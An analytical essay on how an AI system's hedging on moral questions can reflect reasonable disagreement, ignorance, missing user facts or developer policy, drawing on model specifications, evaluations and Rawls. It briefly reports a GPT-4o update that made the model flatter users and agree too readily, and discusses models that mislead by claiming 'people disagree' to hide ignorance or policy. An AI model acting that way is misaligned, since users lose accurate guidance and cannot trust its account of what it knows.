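# Telling reasonable moral disagreement apart from an AI system's own lack of competence

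## Two reasons for an AI system to hedge on a moral question

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often hedge on moral questions, which means they withhold or soften a verdict by listing views, expressing doubt or declining to answer. A system may hedge because informed, reasonable people disagree about the question, or because it does not know enough to answer. These causes call for different replies, but readers often can't tell from a cautious answer which one applies. The difference has some practical importance. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) points out that developers already deploy such systems as companions and medical advisers, and will increasingly have them make decisions on people's behalf.

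Suppose one person asks an assistant whether euthanasia should be legal, and an interpreter at a criminal trial asks whether she may explain a legal term to a witness who seems confused. The assistant tells both that the question is difficult, that there are serious considerations on each side, and that much depends on the circumstances. This is a fair, if thin, description of a real dispute about euthanasia, but it is the wrong answer for the interpreter. Courts have written rules on her question, and a competent system would have told her to ask the judge first.

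### Hedging, disagreement and competence

Whether an answer hedges depends more on its verdict than on its tone. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which draws on some 164,000 explanations of moral judgments, excludes "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" from its list of hedge words because a manual review of 200 occurrences found none that softened a verdict. About two thirds were themselves verdicts, such as "Your reaction is reasonable". Conversely, an answer that surveys the arguments without expressing doubt still hedges if it reaches no conclusion.

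Reasonable disagreement is disagreement that persists among people who are informed, sincere and reasoning competently. This excludes people who would change their minds if they had the facts, people who profess a view because it benefits them, and people whose conclusion rests on a plain error. A question is contested if disagreement remains after these exclusions, and settled if the available reasons clearly support one answer, even if some people reject it. So neither the intensity of public debate nor majority opinion in one country determines whether a question is contested or settled.

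An AI system may also hedge because it lacks moral competence. Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter. A system that reaches the right answer by luck or imitation performs well but lacks competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses their "facsimile problem", the worry that a model may copy the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Hedging is especially prone to this problem because "thoughtful people differ" is easy to imitate and sounds wise in response to almost any question.

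*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) breaks competence into parts that a tester can score: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, attaching reasons to them, reaching a coherent judgment, and recognising when information is missing. Several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features once the researchers had placed them among irrelevant details. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that marking schemes written by frontier models for moral cases capture 83 to 89 percent of the considerations in human-written schemes. These results are compatible because a model may list the considerations that usually matter in a type of case and still miss them in a messy description. Competence therefore has to be judged question by question, and a system's general reputation for moral reasoning does not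 show why it hedged on a particular question.

Some researchers doubt that the word "competence" fits language models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this question contested and distinguishes competence from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and to bear responsibility. Nothing below assumes that models have moral agency. The paper also observes that models can generate answers from several incompatible moral perspectives and need not have a stable standpoint of their own. A model can therefore write a plausible case for each side of nearly any question, including questions that have an answer, so its ability to argue both sides is weak evidence that competent people disagree.

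### Two kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians make a similar distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more knowledge reduces it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty lies in the thing itself and remains however much one learns. For example, someone who has forgotten the date of a battle has epistemic uncertainty about it, while uncertainty about how a fair coin will land is aleatoric.

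*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) applies the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to language models. When a model lacks the information to answer a question, it tends to spread its probability more evenly over the candidate answers, which is epistemic uncertainty. Even when it has the information, it may produce several valid replies because the question is ambiguous or the answer can be phrased in more than one way. This variation is aleatoric uncertainty.

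On a moral question, the spread of views among the people asked is like the randomness of a coin toss. Suppose 55 of every 100 informed people favour legal euthanasia and 45 oppose it. A system that knew this exactly, along with every argument on both sides, still could not predict the next person's answer. Now suppose a system has the same split on a different question, with 55 percent on "the interpreter may explain the term" and 45 percent on "she may not". Here, one page of a state's code for interpreters would bring one of these probabilities close to 100 percent. A formula can separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but it needs more information than a single probability like this.

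The borrowed terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" fit moral questions imperfectly. A spread of views includes those of misinformed or insincere people, so a wide spread alone does not make a question contested. The terms are also used inconsistently. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), the instructions for sorting a model's wrong answers apply "epistemic" to errors stated with confidence and "aleatoric" to errors in which the model admits that it does not know, which is nearly the reverse of the usual sense. Much of the technical work also covers only one of the two kinds of uncertainty. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) estimate whether a model can answer a question before it has produced a word, but they consider only questions with clear-cut answers and exclude contentious ones in politics and philosophy. It is safer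 to use *ignorance* for what the system does not know and *disagreement* for the spread of views among people.

### Four cases

A question can be contested or settled, and a system can know enough about it or not. That gives four combinations.

| Question | Contested or settled? | Does the system know enough? | Right reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should euthanasia be legal? | Contested | Yes | Set out the main views and the reasons for them |
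| Should slavery be legal? | Settled | Yes | No, stated plainly |
| May a court interpreter explain a term to a witness on their own initiative? | Largely settled, by professional codes | Possibly not | Look up the code, or admit to not knowing the rule and name where to find it |
| Should a dementia patient's earlier directive override their present wishes, in a named jurisdiction? | Contested | Possibly not, as to local law and practice | Set out the moral dispute and, separately, admit what is unknown about the law |

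The examples of euthanasia and slavery appear in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave. In its October 2025 text, the assistant gives context on euthanasia without taking a stance, and states clearly that slavery is wrong. Euthanasia is contested because each side can grant the other's facts and still disagree. Someone can accept that some patients suffer terribly and want to die, and still fear what legal killing would do to other patients who feel they are a burden. Someone else can share that fear and still think the choice belongs to the patient. A system that can explain this has little to gain from further reading. If it says "I don't know enough to answer", it misdescribes the situation, and the user will reasonably look for someone who does know, such as a doctor or a professor of ethics. That person will have an opinion, and the user,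 expecting expertise to settle the matter, may mistake one side's view for the answer.

Whether slavery is wrong is a settled question, so an AI system has no reason to hedge on it. Listing perspectives would treat the question as contested, an error called false balance, and claiming not to know the answer would be absurd. The case is useful mainly for testing methods of spotting contested questions, because a method that flags this one is broken.

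The profession has largely settled the interpreter's question, though it looks like an ethical dilemma. The witness has an interest in understanding what is going on, and the court has an interest in a neutral channel. A system working from general principles could weigh these interests at length without reaching an answer, but the profession's rules provide one. Nevada Courts (2025), in their commentary for interpreters, forbid them to add words of their own and require the court's permission before they explain a term that has no direct equivalent. Indiana Courts use nearly the same wording. Under the rules published by the Iowa Legislature (2024), the interpreter explains the difficulty with the judicial officer's permission, then gives the most accurate rendering possible. In guidelines from the National Legal Aid and Defender Association (NLADA), the attorney gives permission. These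 sources differ on who gives permission, but they all require the interpreter to ask for it.

The interpreter asked what she may do, and for someone in her role the rule is most of the answer. A code settles only what a profession requires, and it can be wrong. People could reasonably argue about whether this one should be looser. But if the assistant tells her that people disagree, she has no reason to look further. She will probably follow her sympathies and explain the term, adding words to the proceedings that neither the lawyer nor the witness spoke. The assistant would have helped her far more by saying "I don't know the rule in your state; check the court's code for interpreters" than by writing a polished essay on neutrality and compassion.

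The dementia case combines both difficulties. Suppose a woman signs a directive, while her mind is sound, refusing treatment for infections if she ever develops severe dementia. Years later she has severe dementia and pneumonia, but she seems content and says she wants to get better. One view is that the directive should govern, because she made it when she could still judge her life as a whole, and such a document is meant to bind others when she can no longer speak for herself. Another view is that she has interests now, and should not lose a life she enjoys because of a decision she no longer remembers or understands. The two views disagree about whether a person's authority over her own care continues after she loses the capacities that gave her that authority. Knowing more law will not resolve that disagreement. But the family also needs to know how much force the directive has under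 local law, who decides when it conflicts with her present wishes, and what hospitals there do in practice. Those are at least partly questions of fact, and an AI system may not have the answers.

A single hedge over the whole question fails the family, whichever reason it gives. If the reply is "people disagree", they may never learn that a statute already specifies who decides. If it is "I'm not sure, consult a lawyer", they may expect the lawyer to answer the moral question, when a lawyer can only advise them on the law.

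These harms are inferences from what a sensible person would do after each reply, and how often they occur is an empirical question. A mistaken "people disagree" is probably worse than a mistaken "I don't know", because it gives the user little reason to ask anyone else and so is unlikely to be corrected. A user who is told "I don't know" will probably ask someone else, who may explain that the experts are divided.

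The absence of a hedge is no more reliable as a signal. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) observes that people's indecision over a moral dilemma can reflect an unresolved conflict rather than incapacity. Yet the language models in that study almost never expressed indecision about how to allocate kidneys, even when the task explicitly allowed it. A firm answer may reflect a settled question or false certainty about a contested one.

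### Two other causes of hedging

An AI system often hedges on a moral question because the user has left out facts about their own case, rather than because people disagree or the system lacks knowledge about the world. Suppose a man asks whether it would be wrong to move his father into a care home against the father's wishes. The answer depends on whether the father understands the danger of living alone, what help is available at home, and what the son once promised him. The system can't look these facts up, but the son knows most of them, so it should ask him or give an answer for each of the likelier possibilities. Kilov and colleagues count recognising such gaps as part of moral competence and criticise earlier tests for neglecting it, so a hedge of this kind can be a sign that the system is reasoning well. A rough way to tell it from ignorance is to check where the missing information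 can be found. The system should ask for facts the user could supply in a sentence, but it should already know or look up anything in a public code or statute.

The other cause is a policy of reticence, under which the developer has the system keep its verdict to itself. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, asks Claude to lean towards balanced information on political questions and generally to avoid volunteering political opinions, and compares this to the reserve of most professionals who deal with the public. A doctor who does not discuss abortion politics with her patients may still hold a well-founded view, so they can't infer much from her silence about how much she knows, or conclude from it that the question has no answer.

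*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) provides experimental evidence that this kind of reticence is common. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers. Scripted users, identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, asked about one of five topics and pressed twice for a direct answer. An answer that took no position counted as a refusal. When asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, a question with nothing at stake, every system went along with the user. On abortion, GPT engaged with everyone, Google's Gemma refused everyone, and Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost nobody else. Timoneda concludes that political restraint is "a policy, not a missing capacity".

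The pizza result alone does not support that conclusion, because it shows that the systems can take a side but gives little evidence about whether they know enough to take one on abortion. Claude's pattern is better evidence, because what a system knows about abortion does not change with the politics of the person asking. Timoneda uses "policy" to include habits that emerge in training as well as rules that a company imposes, and an outside observer usually cannot tell which produced a given refusal.

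Reticence is also easy to mistake for a report of disagreement, because the two tend to appear on the same questions. In Timoneda's experiment, five of the six systems did not change their position for any user on climate change and Nazism. A user who sees a system take a clear position on those topics but not on abortion could reasonably infer that nobody can establish an answer on abortion, when the developer may simply not want its product to give one. A reply such as "I don't give opinions on this, but here are the main arguments" at least distinguishes reticence from a report of disagreement.

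## What written rules for AI models say about contested questions

Some developers publish a model specification, a document on how their models should behave, and train and grade their models against it. Its wording therefore affects when a model hedges. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both contain rules for questions people disagree about and rules for things the model does not know. But these rules are separate, and the documents include little guidance on how a model should work out which one applies.

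### The Model Spec on moral questions

OpenAI released the first Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it repeatedly. The version of 11 April 2025 gives each rule a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody outside the company can override a platform-level rule. Users and developers can override a user-level rule, but only explicitly. Context alone can override a guideline. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate voice has implicitly set aside the guideline against swearing.

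OpenAI's rules on moral questions are part of a user-level default that the assistant should take an objective point of view. The assistant should answer a moral question with context, such as laws, social norms and the views of different cultures, and not take a stance. On euthanasia, for example, it might report that some legal systems permit it under strict conditions while others forbid it, and that the arguments range from personal autonomy to the sanctity of life. OpenAI makes an exception for violations of fundamental human rights. If a user asks whether genocide is bad or slavery is wrong, the assistant should answer yes. OpenAI also forbids false neutrality where there is "no moral ambiguity", so if a user asks a loaded question such as why racism is good, the assistant should not accept the moral claim built into it.

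These rules all depend on whether a question is settled or contested, and they give sensible results for euthanasia and slavery. They are less helpful for questions between those two, because a model can apply the ban on false neutrality only if it already knows that the question is settled. The reference to human rights is easier to use, since treaties and declarations list many violations and a model can look them up. But it misses some settled questions and fits some contested ones. Torturing a dog for fun is plainly wrong, yet it violates no human right. In the dispute over abortion, both sides appeal to a fundamental right, one to life and the other to control over one's own body.

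Under another OpenAI rule, an answer that covers several views should give each one attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. These two measures can conflict even on factual questions, because many people may believe in a remedy that failed every trial. Moral questions are harder, because evidence bears on only part of the dispute. Researchers can find out whether patients feel pressed to die in places where euthanasia is legal, but they cannot measure how much a patient's own choice should count against that pressure. Once both sides accept the facts, the rule can only divide attention by how many people hold each view. In many societies of the early eighteenth century, that would probably have given most of the space to people who accepted slavery. The result also depends on which population the model counts, since opinion on euthanasia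 differs greatly between countries.

OpenAI gives whether it is fair that tall people have an advantage in certain sports as an example of an inherently subjective question. It says the assistant should acknowledge the subjectivity and offer more than one perspective, such as that height is natural variation or that it creates an inherent advantage. This is an odd example because both statements are true. The difficulty is mostly that "fair" is ambiguous. Tall basketball players have done nothing unfair if the word means that everyone plays by the same rules, but the sport is unfair to short people if it means that everyone has an equal chance of winning. A reply that separated these meanings would leave a much smaller disagreement, perhaps over whether basketball should have height classes, like boxing's weight classes. A model that learned from the example as written might report disagreement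 wherever a word is ambiguous.

### The separate rule on uncertainty

Elsewhere in the April 2025 text, OpenAI tells the assistant to express uncertainty when a question goes beyond its knowledge, reasoning or available information. As a rule of thumb, it should do so when the uncertainty would or should affect what the user does, especially when the stakes are high. The uncertainty may come from gaps in the assistant's knowledge, outdated information, unclear instructions or unpredictable future events. It may also arise because the nature of the world rules out a definite answer, as with subjective experiences and chance events.

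This list comes close to distinguishing ignorance from disagreement, because it separates what the assistant doesn't know from what nobody could know. But a moral dispute among informed people fits neither description well. Opponents of euthanasia, for example, think the other side is wrong. They don't think they are reporting a subjective experience, and the dispute isn't about a chance event.

In the first Model Spec, OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking works for a question such as the interpreter's, where a code contains the rule and the assistant either knows it or does not. It cannot be applied to two replies about euthanasia unless someone first decides which verdict is right, and OpenAI wants the assistant to leave that decision to the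 user.

The two rules also differ in authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of the February 2025 version, lists objectivity as a user-level rule and the expression of uncertainty as a guideline. If a user writes, "Keep it short, I'm about to go into court," the assistant could take this as an implicit reason to drop its remark that it has not checked the local rule, but it would need an explicit request to drop its neutrality. This ordering probably serves the interpreter badly, because she needs the admission of ignorance more than neutrality.

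OpenAI wrote the two rules for different problems. It lists expressing uncertainty among the remedies for execution errors, which also include giving someone the wrong dose of a medicine. It presents political neutrality as something to reconcile with helping users explore ideas freely. Each rule makes sense for its own purpose, but when a model has to choose between them, it can follow a clause of the Model Spec and still not help the user. If it treats the interpreter's question as an ethical dilemma, it will describe the competing considerations and take no stance, which doesn't help her. It would help her by treating the question as a gap in its knowledge, because it would then look up the code or admit that it does not know the rule, as the Model Spec also allows.

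### What OpenAI changed in 2025 and 2026

The clauses on euthanasia and slavery were still in OpenAI's text of October 2025. The larger changes came on 18 August 2026, when, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and removed guidance written for pre-reasoning models.

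The guidance on premises matters for moral questions too, because users can introduce false balance by how they word a question. Suppose someone asks, "Since doctors are split on whether vaccines cause autism, should parents be free to refuse them?" People reasonably disagree about how much freedom parents should have here, but doctors are not split on the medical claim. If the assistant only surveys the views on parental freedom, the user keeps the false belief. An unsupported premise needs different treatment from a false one. If the user says that a particular hospital ignores patients' directives, the assistant may be unable to check. It can say it doesn't know whether the claim is true and still set out the moral disagreement about directives.

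On 29 October 2026 OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec and reorganised the rules around five values: the model should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and transparent, support people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions do not explicitly address a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. Care includes following relevant professional norms. OpenAI means the norms for the model's own work, but a model that takes such norms seriously may be more likely to look for an interpreter's professional code.

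Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can now take a side when asked, and should otherwise approach questions objectively. This may be a smaller change than it appears, because objectivity was already a default that users could override by asking. If a model takes a side on request, users can also investigate a hedge by asking "what do you think, and why?", which may reveal whether the model has a reasoned view. This check is imperfect because a model can produce plausible reasons for a view it has no good basis for.

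Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the October text philosophically and practically similar to its predecessor. The 2025 clauses are therefore still a fair guide to OpenAI's general approach, though the company adjusted some defaults. Anyone judging a particular model should also check its age, because in April 2025 OpenAI instructed the assistant to follow the version it was trained on and ignore earlier and later ones. A model can therefore break the current rules while doing what it was trained to do.

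### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude to represent several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. This condition is broader than reasonable disagreement. Consensus may also be lacking because many people are badly informed, or because some of them gain from a false belief.

Anthropic comes closer to describing reasonable disagreement in its guidance on even-handedness. It wants Claude to be reticent mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, as with the ethics of abortion. It adds that even-handedness does not justify false balance, and that Claude should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Its example of a clear case is the roundness of the Earth, whereas OpenAI's examples, genocide and slavery, are moral. The difference could matter because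 a model that took Anthropic's two examples as typical might state facts plainly but treat every moral question as open. Anthropic probably doesn't want that, and including a settled moral question as an example would have made its intention clearer.

Anthropic asks Claude to hold calibrated uncertainty across different moral views instead of adopting one fixed framework, and to approach moral questions with the rigour and humility that suit open empirical ones. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80 percent of the days when she gives an 80 percent chance of rain, which someone can check. Nobody has a record of correct answers about euthanasia to compare with a model's confidence, so calibration in ethics is more an attitude than a measurable property. A confidence of 60 percent in a moral view also doesn't show whether the model has weighed strong arguments on each side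 or missed one that would settle the matter.

Under Anthropic's honesty norms, Claude should acknowledge when it lacks relevant knowledge and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. Suppose a model withholds its view on abortion because its policy is to be reticent, but tells the user only that thoughtful people disagree. That statement is true but misleading, so on a strict reading of these norms the model should give the real reason. Anthropic allows Claude to decline to share an opinion, and notes that an explicit refusal need not be vague. The same norms would forbid a model that does not know the interpreter's rule from concealing this by saying that views differ.

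Honesty norms protect users only if the model can tell why it is hedging. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A model with good judgment can handle cases that the rule-writers didn't foresee, but a model that lacks moral competence on a question may also misjudge whether the question is contested. It could miss the consideration that settles the matter, sincerely conclude that reasonable people disagree, and mislead the user without violating the honesty norms. Written rules have a similar weakness in cases their examples don't cover, though outsiders can at least check the examples.

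### Government purchasing rules and other developers

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the language models that US federal agencies buy. The first is truth-seeking, which means a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". The second is ideological neutrality, which means a model must be a nonpartisan tool, and developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on writing these principles into contracts and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing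 procedures.

The order ties expressions of uncertainty to whether the available information is incomplete or contradictory. Information is incomplete when nobody has established the answer, and contradictory when good sources conflict. Neither condition covers a model that does not know a well-documented rule, although a buyer could treat a confident wrong answer as a failure of truthfulness. The order also leaves unclear which judgments count as "ideological". Hardly anyone would object to a model that calls slavery wrong, but vendors will find it harder to decide how models should handle moral claims that one political party accepts and the other rejects. The safest commercial choice may be to hedge on all of them. The order lets vendors disclose ideological judgments through documents such as system prompts and specifications, which gives them another reason to publish specifications.

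xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has published some of the system prompts, or standing instructions, that it gives them. In July 2025 it told Grok 4 to search for sources representing all parties when a controversial query required a search, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. An instruction to search is useful here because it can reduce ignorance before the model answers. But a search that aims to represent all parties will return several parties even on a settled question. Microsoft published a rulebook of its own in September 2026, as Constantin notes.

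The table compares the documents on the causes to which they tie hedging.

| Document | Hedging tied to the state of the question? | Hedging tied to the state of the system? | Help in telling which applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 texts | Yes: context without a stance, except on clear violations of human rights | Yes, in a separate guideline on uncertainty | Examples, and a list of causes of uncertainty that leaves out moral disagreement |
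| Claude's constitution | Yes: reticence where reasonable, informed people disagree | Yes, in the norms on honesty and calibration | A description of contested questions, with the rest left to the model's judgment |
| Executive Order 14319 | Yes: uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory | Not explicitly | None |
| xAI's prompts for Grok 4 | Yes: a range of sources on controversial queries | Only indirectly, through the instruction to search | None |

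The gap in the last column matters most when a question is contested and the system also lacks relevant knowledge, as in the dementia case. A reply such as "This is a difficult area and views and laws vary" would comply with both OpenAI's rule on moral questions and its guideline on uncertainty, but it would not give the family the help they need.

### The developers' reasons and their critics

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) appeals to users' autonomy and intellectual freedom, and explains that the company does not want to adjudicate morality broadly. OpenAI had already made the argument from intellectual freedom in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which accompanied the February 2025 version. The worry is reasonable, because if one product gave hundreds of millions of people the same verdict on euthanasia, its developer would have more influence over moral opinion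 than most people would want a company to have. The October 2026 text, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, extends the concern to individual choices, saying that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs.

OpenAI also has a practical reason for writing specific rules. It concedes in the April 2025 text that an assistant could in theory work out from general principles how to combine political neutrality with free discussion, but leaving the assistant to do this as it responds makes its behaviour harder to predict.

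These arguments give a model good reason to keep its verdict to itself, but weaker reason to tell the user that the question is balanced. A company that does not want to adjudicate euthanasia can have its model present both sides and decline to give an opinion, without implying anything about how strong each side is. These arguments also give a model no reason to hide its ignorance, since users are less able to decide freely when they don't know what the model failed to check. And OpenAI cannot avoid adjudicating altogether, because it has already treated slavery as a settled question and euthanasia as an open one by having the assistant condemn the first and stay neutral on the second.

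To get outside help with such decisions, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave for *Collective alignment* (2025). It found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and it changed the text in response to some of the disagreements. The release notes list this public input among the sources of the Model Spec's September 2025 clarifications, which included changes to the part on seeking the truth. A survey like this can show whether the public finds the rules acceptable. It is weaker evidence that the rules sort questions correctly, because people may prefer a neutral answer to one that contradicts them, even when the available reasons clearly support one side.

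In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Mowshowitz worried that the first version's rule on objectivity would encourage both-sidesism, let popular opinion decide how much attention a view receives, and fail to separate facts from values. The last objection matters most for hedging. A dispute about euthanasia, for example, involves factual claims, on which a model may be well or badly informed, and value judgments, on which informed people differ. If the model treats the whole dispute as a "topic with multiple perspectives", it may present a checkable factual error as one of the perspectives.

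The later exceptions for human rights and moral clarity partly address the charge of both-sidesism. They do not address Mowshowitz's complaint that many of the new examples in the October 2026 text have overdetermined answers and so fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The older examples, slavery and euthanasia, have the same problem, because almost any method of sorting moral questions will classify them correctly. It would be more instructive to see how OpenAI classifies the morality of smacking a child, paying someone for a kidney, or buying meat from factory farms, and why. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish such a list, since each entry would start an argument about the company's own opinions. But a model has to answer these questions anyway, and without examples it will classify them by whatever pattern it absorbed in training.

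Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes that AI answers on controversial topics should aim for "maximum equal approval", meaning that as many people as possible on each side agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and that the same percentage of each side approves. An answer with 75 percent approval on each side meets the equal-approval condition, while one with 95 percent on one side and 60 percent on the other does not, although its average is higher. Stray rejects objectivity as a guide because he finds the concept not coherent enough to be useful, and he considers accuracy insufficient because a speaker can deceive people using only true facts.

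Stray's standard has an advantage over counting opinions, because a minority view can get a fair description without the model deciding who is right. But the standard is defined for controversial topics, so somebody must first decide which topics are controversial. If a developer applied it to slavery, an answer would need the approval of the few people who defend slavery. The standard also wouldn't detect ignorance, since both sides might approve of a courteous summary that omitted a statute neither of them knew about.

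### What compliance scores can show

Developers concede that their models do not fully follow these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter and agree with users too readily, which OpenAI's own rules prohibit. To audit such gaps, the researchers broke developers' published rules into more than 100 statements, generated prompts to test each one, and had language models judge the replies. They tested 16 models from six developers and found differences in compliance of up to 20 percent. Their minimum standard for consistency is that a developer's model should follow the developer's rules when judged by the developer's own judging model.

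A failure on this standard is informative because the developer can't easily blame a hostile judge, but a pass is less informative on moral questions. If the model and the judge learned from similar data, both may treat a settled question as contested. The judge will then approve the model's hedging, and the model will get a perfect consistency score despite the error.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of whether replies comply with its Model Spec. The test has 596 prompts covering 225 "focus areas", each an important clause of the Model Spec. Models helped to write the prompts and marking notes, and researchers reviewed them by hand. The researchers also wrote sample replies, labelled them as compliant or not, and checked that the marking notes led to the same verdicts. GPT-5 Thinking scores each reply from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec, the conversation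 and the marking note. It scores each reply five times, and the reply counts as compliant only if the median score is 6 or 7.

| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The 17-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking is too large to be chance. With 596 prompts, a score near 88 percent has a margin of error of about ±2.6 points, so the gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be noise. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own replies, which may have raised its score slightly. Guo and Wolfe caution that some improvement is expected because the Model Spec changed after OpenAI trained the older models, and that the absolute scores do not reflect how important or common each situation is. The results also predate the October 2026 rewrite and the GPT-6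 models.

The main limitation in telling disagreement from ignorance is the small number of prompts per clause, an average of 2.6 (596 prompts for 225 clauses). A model's record on the rule about moral questions may rest on two or three conversations, and one changed reply could move it from perfect to poor. Guo and Wolfe call the picture low-resolution, and they chose simple, everyday scenarios over trick questions. Such scenarios are more likely to resemble slavery or euthanasia than the cases in between.

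The grader also sees only the reply, a limitation that adding prompts would not remove. In one published test item, a developer limits a chatbot to one haiku per response, and a user then asks for three. Counting the poems shows whether the model complied. But a neutral answer on euthanasia looks the same whether the model understands the dispute or has learned to answer neutrally whenever a question sounds moral.

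A tester could learn more from pairs of questions that sound equally difficult, one contested and the other settled by a professional code. A model that hedges by habit will hedge on both. The tester could then give the model the code and ask the settled question again. If the hedge disappears, the model probably lacked the information. If it remains, the cause is more likely habit, policy or a failure to see that the code applies.

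## Deciding whether a moral question is reasonably contested

To build such pairs, a tester has to know which questions are contested, and developers' lists of clear cases cover only a few questions. The tester can't classify the rest by counting opinions, because people often disagree for reasons that have little to do with how hard a question is. Some people refuse to register as organ donors because they believe doctors try less hard to save a registered donor. Many of them might change their minds if they learned that the doctors treating a patient have no part in transplants. A factory owner may sincerely defend child labour because he profits from it. Someone else may condemn a treatment as unnatural but still take antibiotics. If people knew the relevant facts, had nothing to gain and applied their principles consistently, little disagreement might remain.

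### The burdens of judgment

Some disagreement would remain even then. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) lists six causes of it, which he calls the burdens of judgment. The dispute over whether people should be free to sell a kidney illustrates all six.

1. The evidence conflicts and is hard to assess. Payment might increase the supply of kidneys, or it might put off people who would have given one for nothing.
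2. People who agree on what matters may weigh it differently. Two people can both care about patients on the waiting list and about poor sellers, and still rank them in opposite orders.
3. Concepts are vague at the edges. It is unclear whether an offer exploits a seller who is better off for accepting it.
4. People's lives shape how they assess evidence and weigh values. A man who has spent four years on dialysis will probably see the offer differently from a woman whose neighbours sold whatever they could to pay their debts.
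5. Different kinds of moral consideration lie on each side, which makes an overall assessment difficult. There is no obvious way to compare a right to decide about one's own body with the wrong of treating bodies as goods.
6. No society has room for every value, so it has to choose. A country cannot both keep the human body out of the market and have the extra kidneys that a market might bring.

Rawls contrasts these with prejudice, bias, self-interest and wilfulness, which also cause disagreement but not the reasonable kind.

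The list of burdens of judgment is hard to apply, because almost every dispute involves a vague concept and some conflicting evidence. A plantation owner could have truthfully said that his life had shaped how he weighed the values at stake in slavery. So a dispute isn't reasonable just because it involves one of these burdens. The burdens would also have to cause people to disagree even after they had corrected their errors and set aside their own interests.

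Rawls also uses "reasonable" in a political sense. Reasonable people offer others fair terms of cooperation, keep to them if others do, and accept what follows from the burdens of judgment, including toleration of doctrines they reject. This definition excludes autocrats and religious fundamentalists, however learned and sincere. It makes sense for designing a constitution, but it combines how a person reached a view with how they would treat people who reject it. A theologian who wants a state church may still be an informed and competent party to the dispute about abortion.

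Reasonable disagreement also doesn't imply that no answer is right. Rawls accepts that reasonable doctrines cannot all be true, and that people are not unreasonable to keep believing their own. *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* attributes to Charles Larmore the view that the burdens of judgment can support liberal politics without relying on scepticism. A model that moves from "informed people disagree about this" to "there is no right answer" adds a second, disputed claim.

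### Three criteria from the classroom

Schoolteachers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, follows the philosopher of education Michael Hand in calling teaching directive if the teacher intends to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, and non-directive if the teacher intends not to. *Reading Task Controversial Issue* (2026), a study guide to one of Hand's articles, lists three possible criteria for deciding which questions to teach in which way: behavioural, political and epistemic.

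The behavioural criterion counts a question as controversial if people disagree about it. Its main attraction is that an outsider can apply it without taking a side. But a few people deny that the Holocaust happened, and that does not make it controversial. Requiring more dissenters helps only a little, since any threshold is arbitrary and a determined group can recruit enough people to meet it. Robert Dearden, whose 1981 article shaped much of the later debate, objected that a group could make anything controversial simply by asserting the opposite. Tillson mentions a narrower version, proposed by Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, under which a political issue is open if it is being contested in places such as legislatures, courts and elections. This version has a good educational purpose, because pupils will have to vote on such issues. But it would also have made slavery an open question in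 the United States in 1850. And if everyone accepts an injustice, the behavioural criterion makes it a settled matter that the injustice is acceptable.

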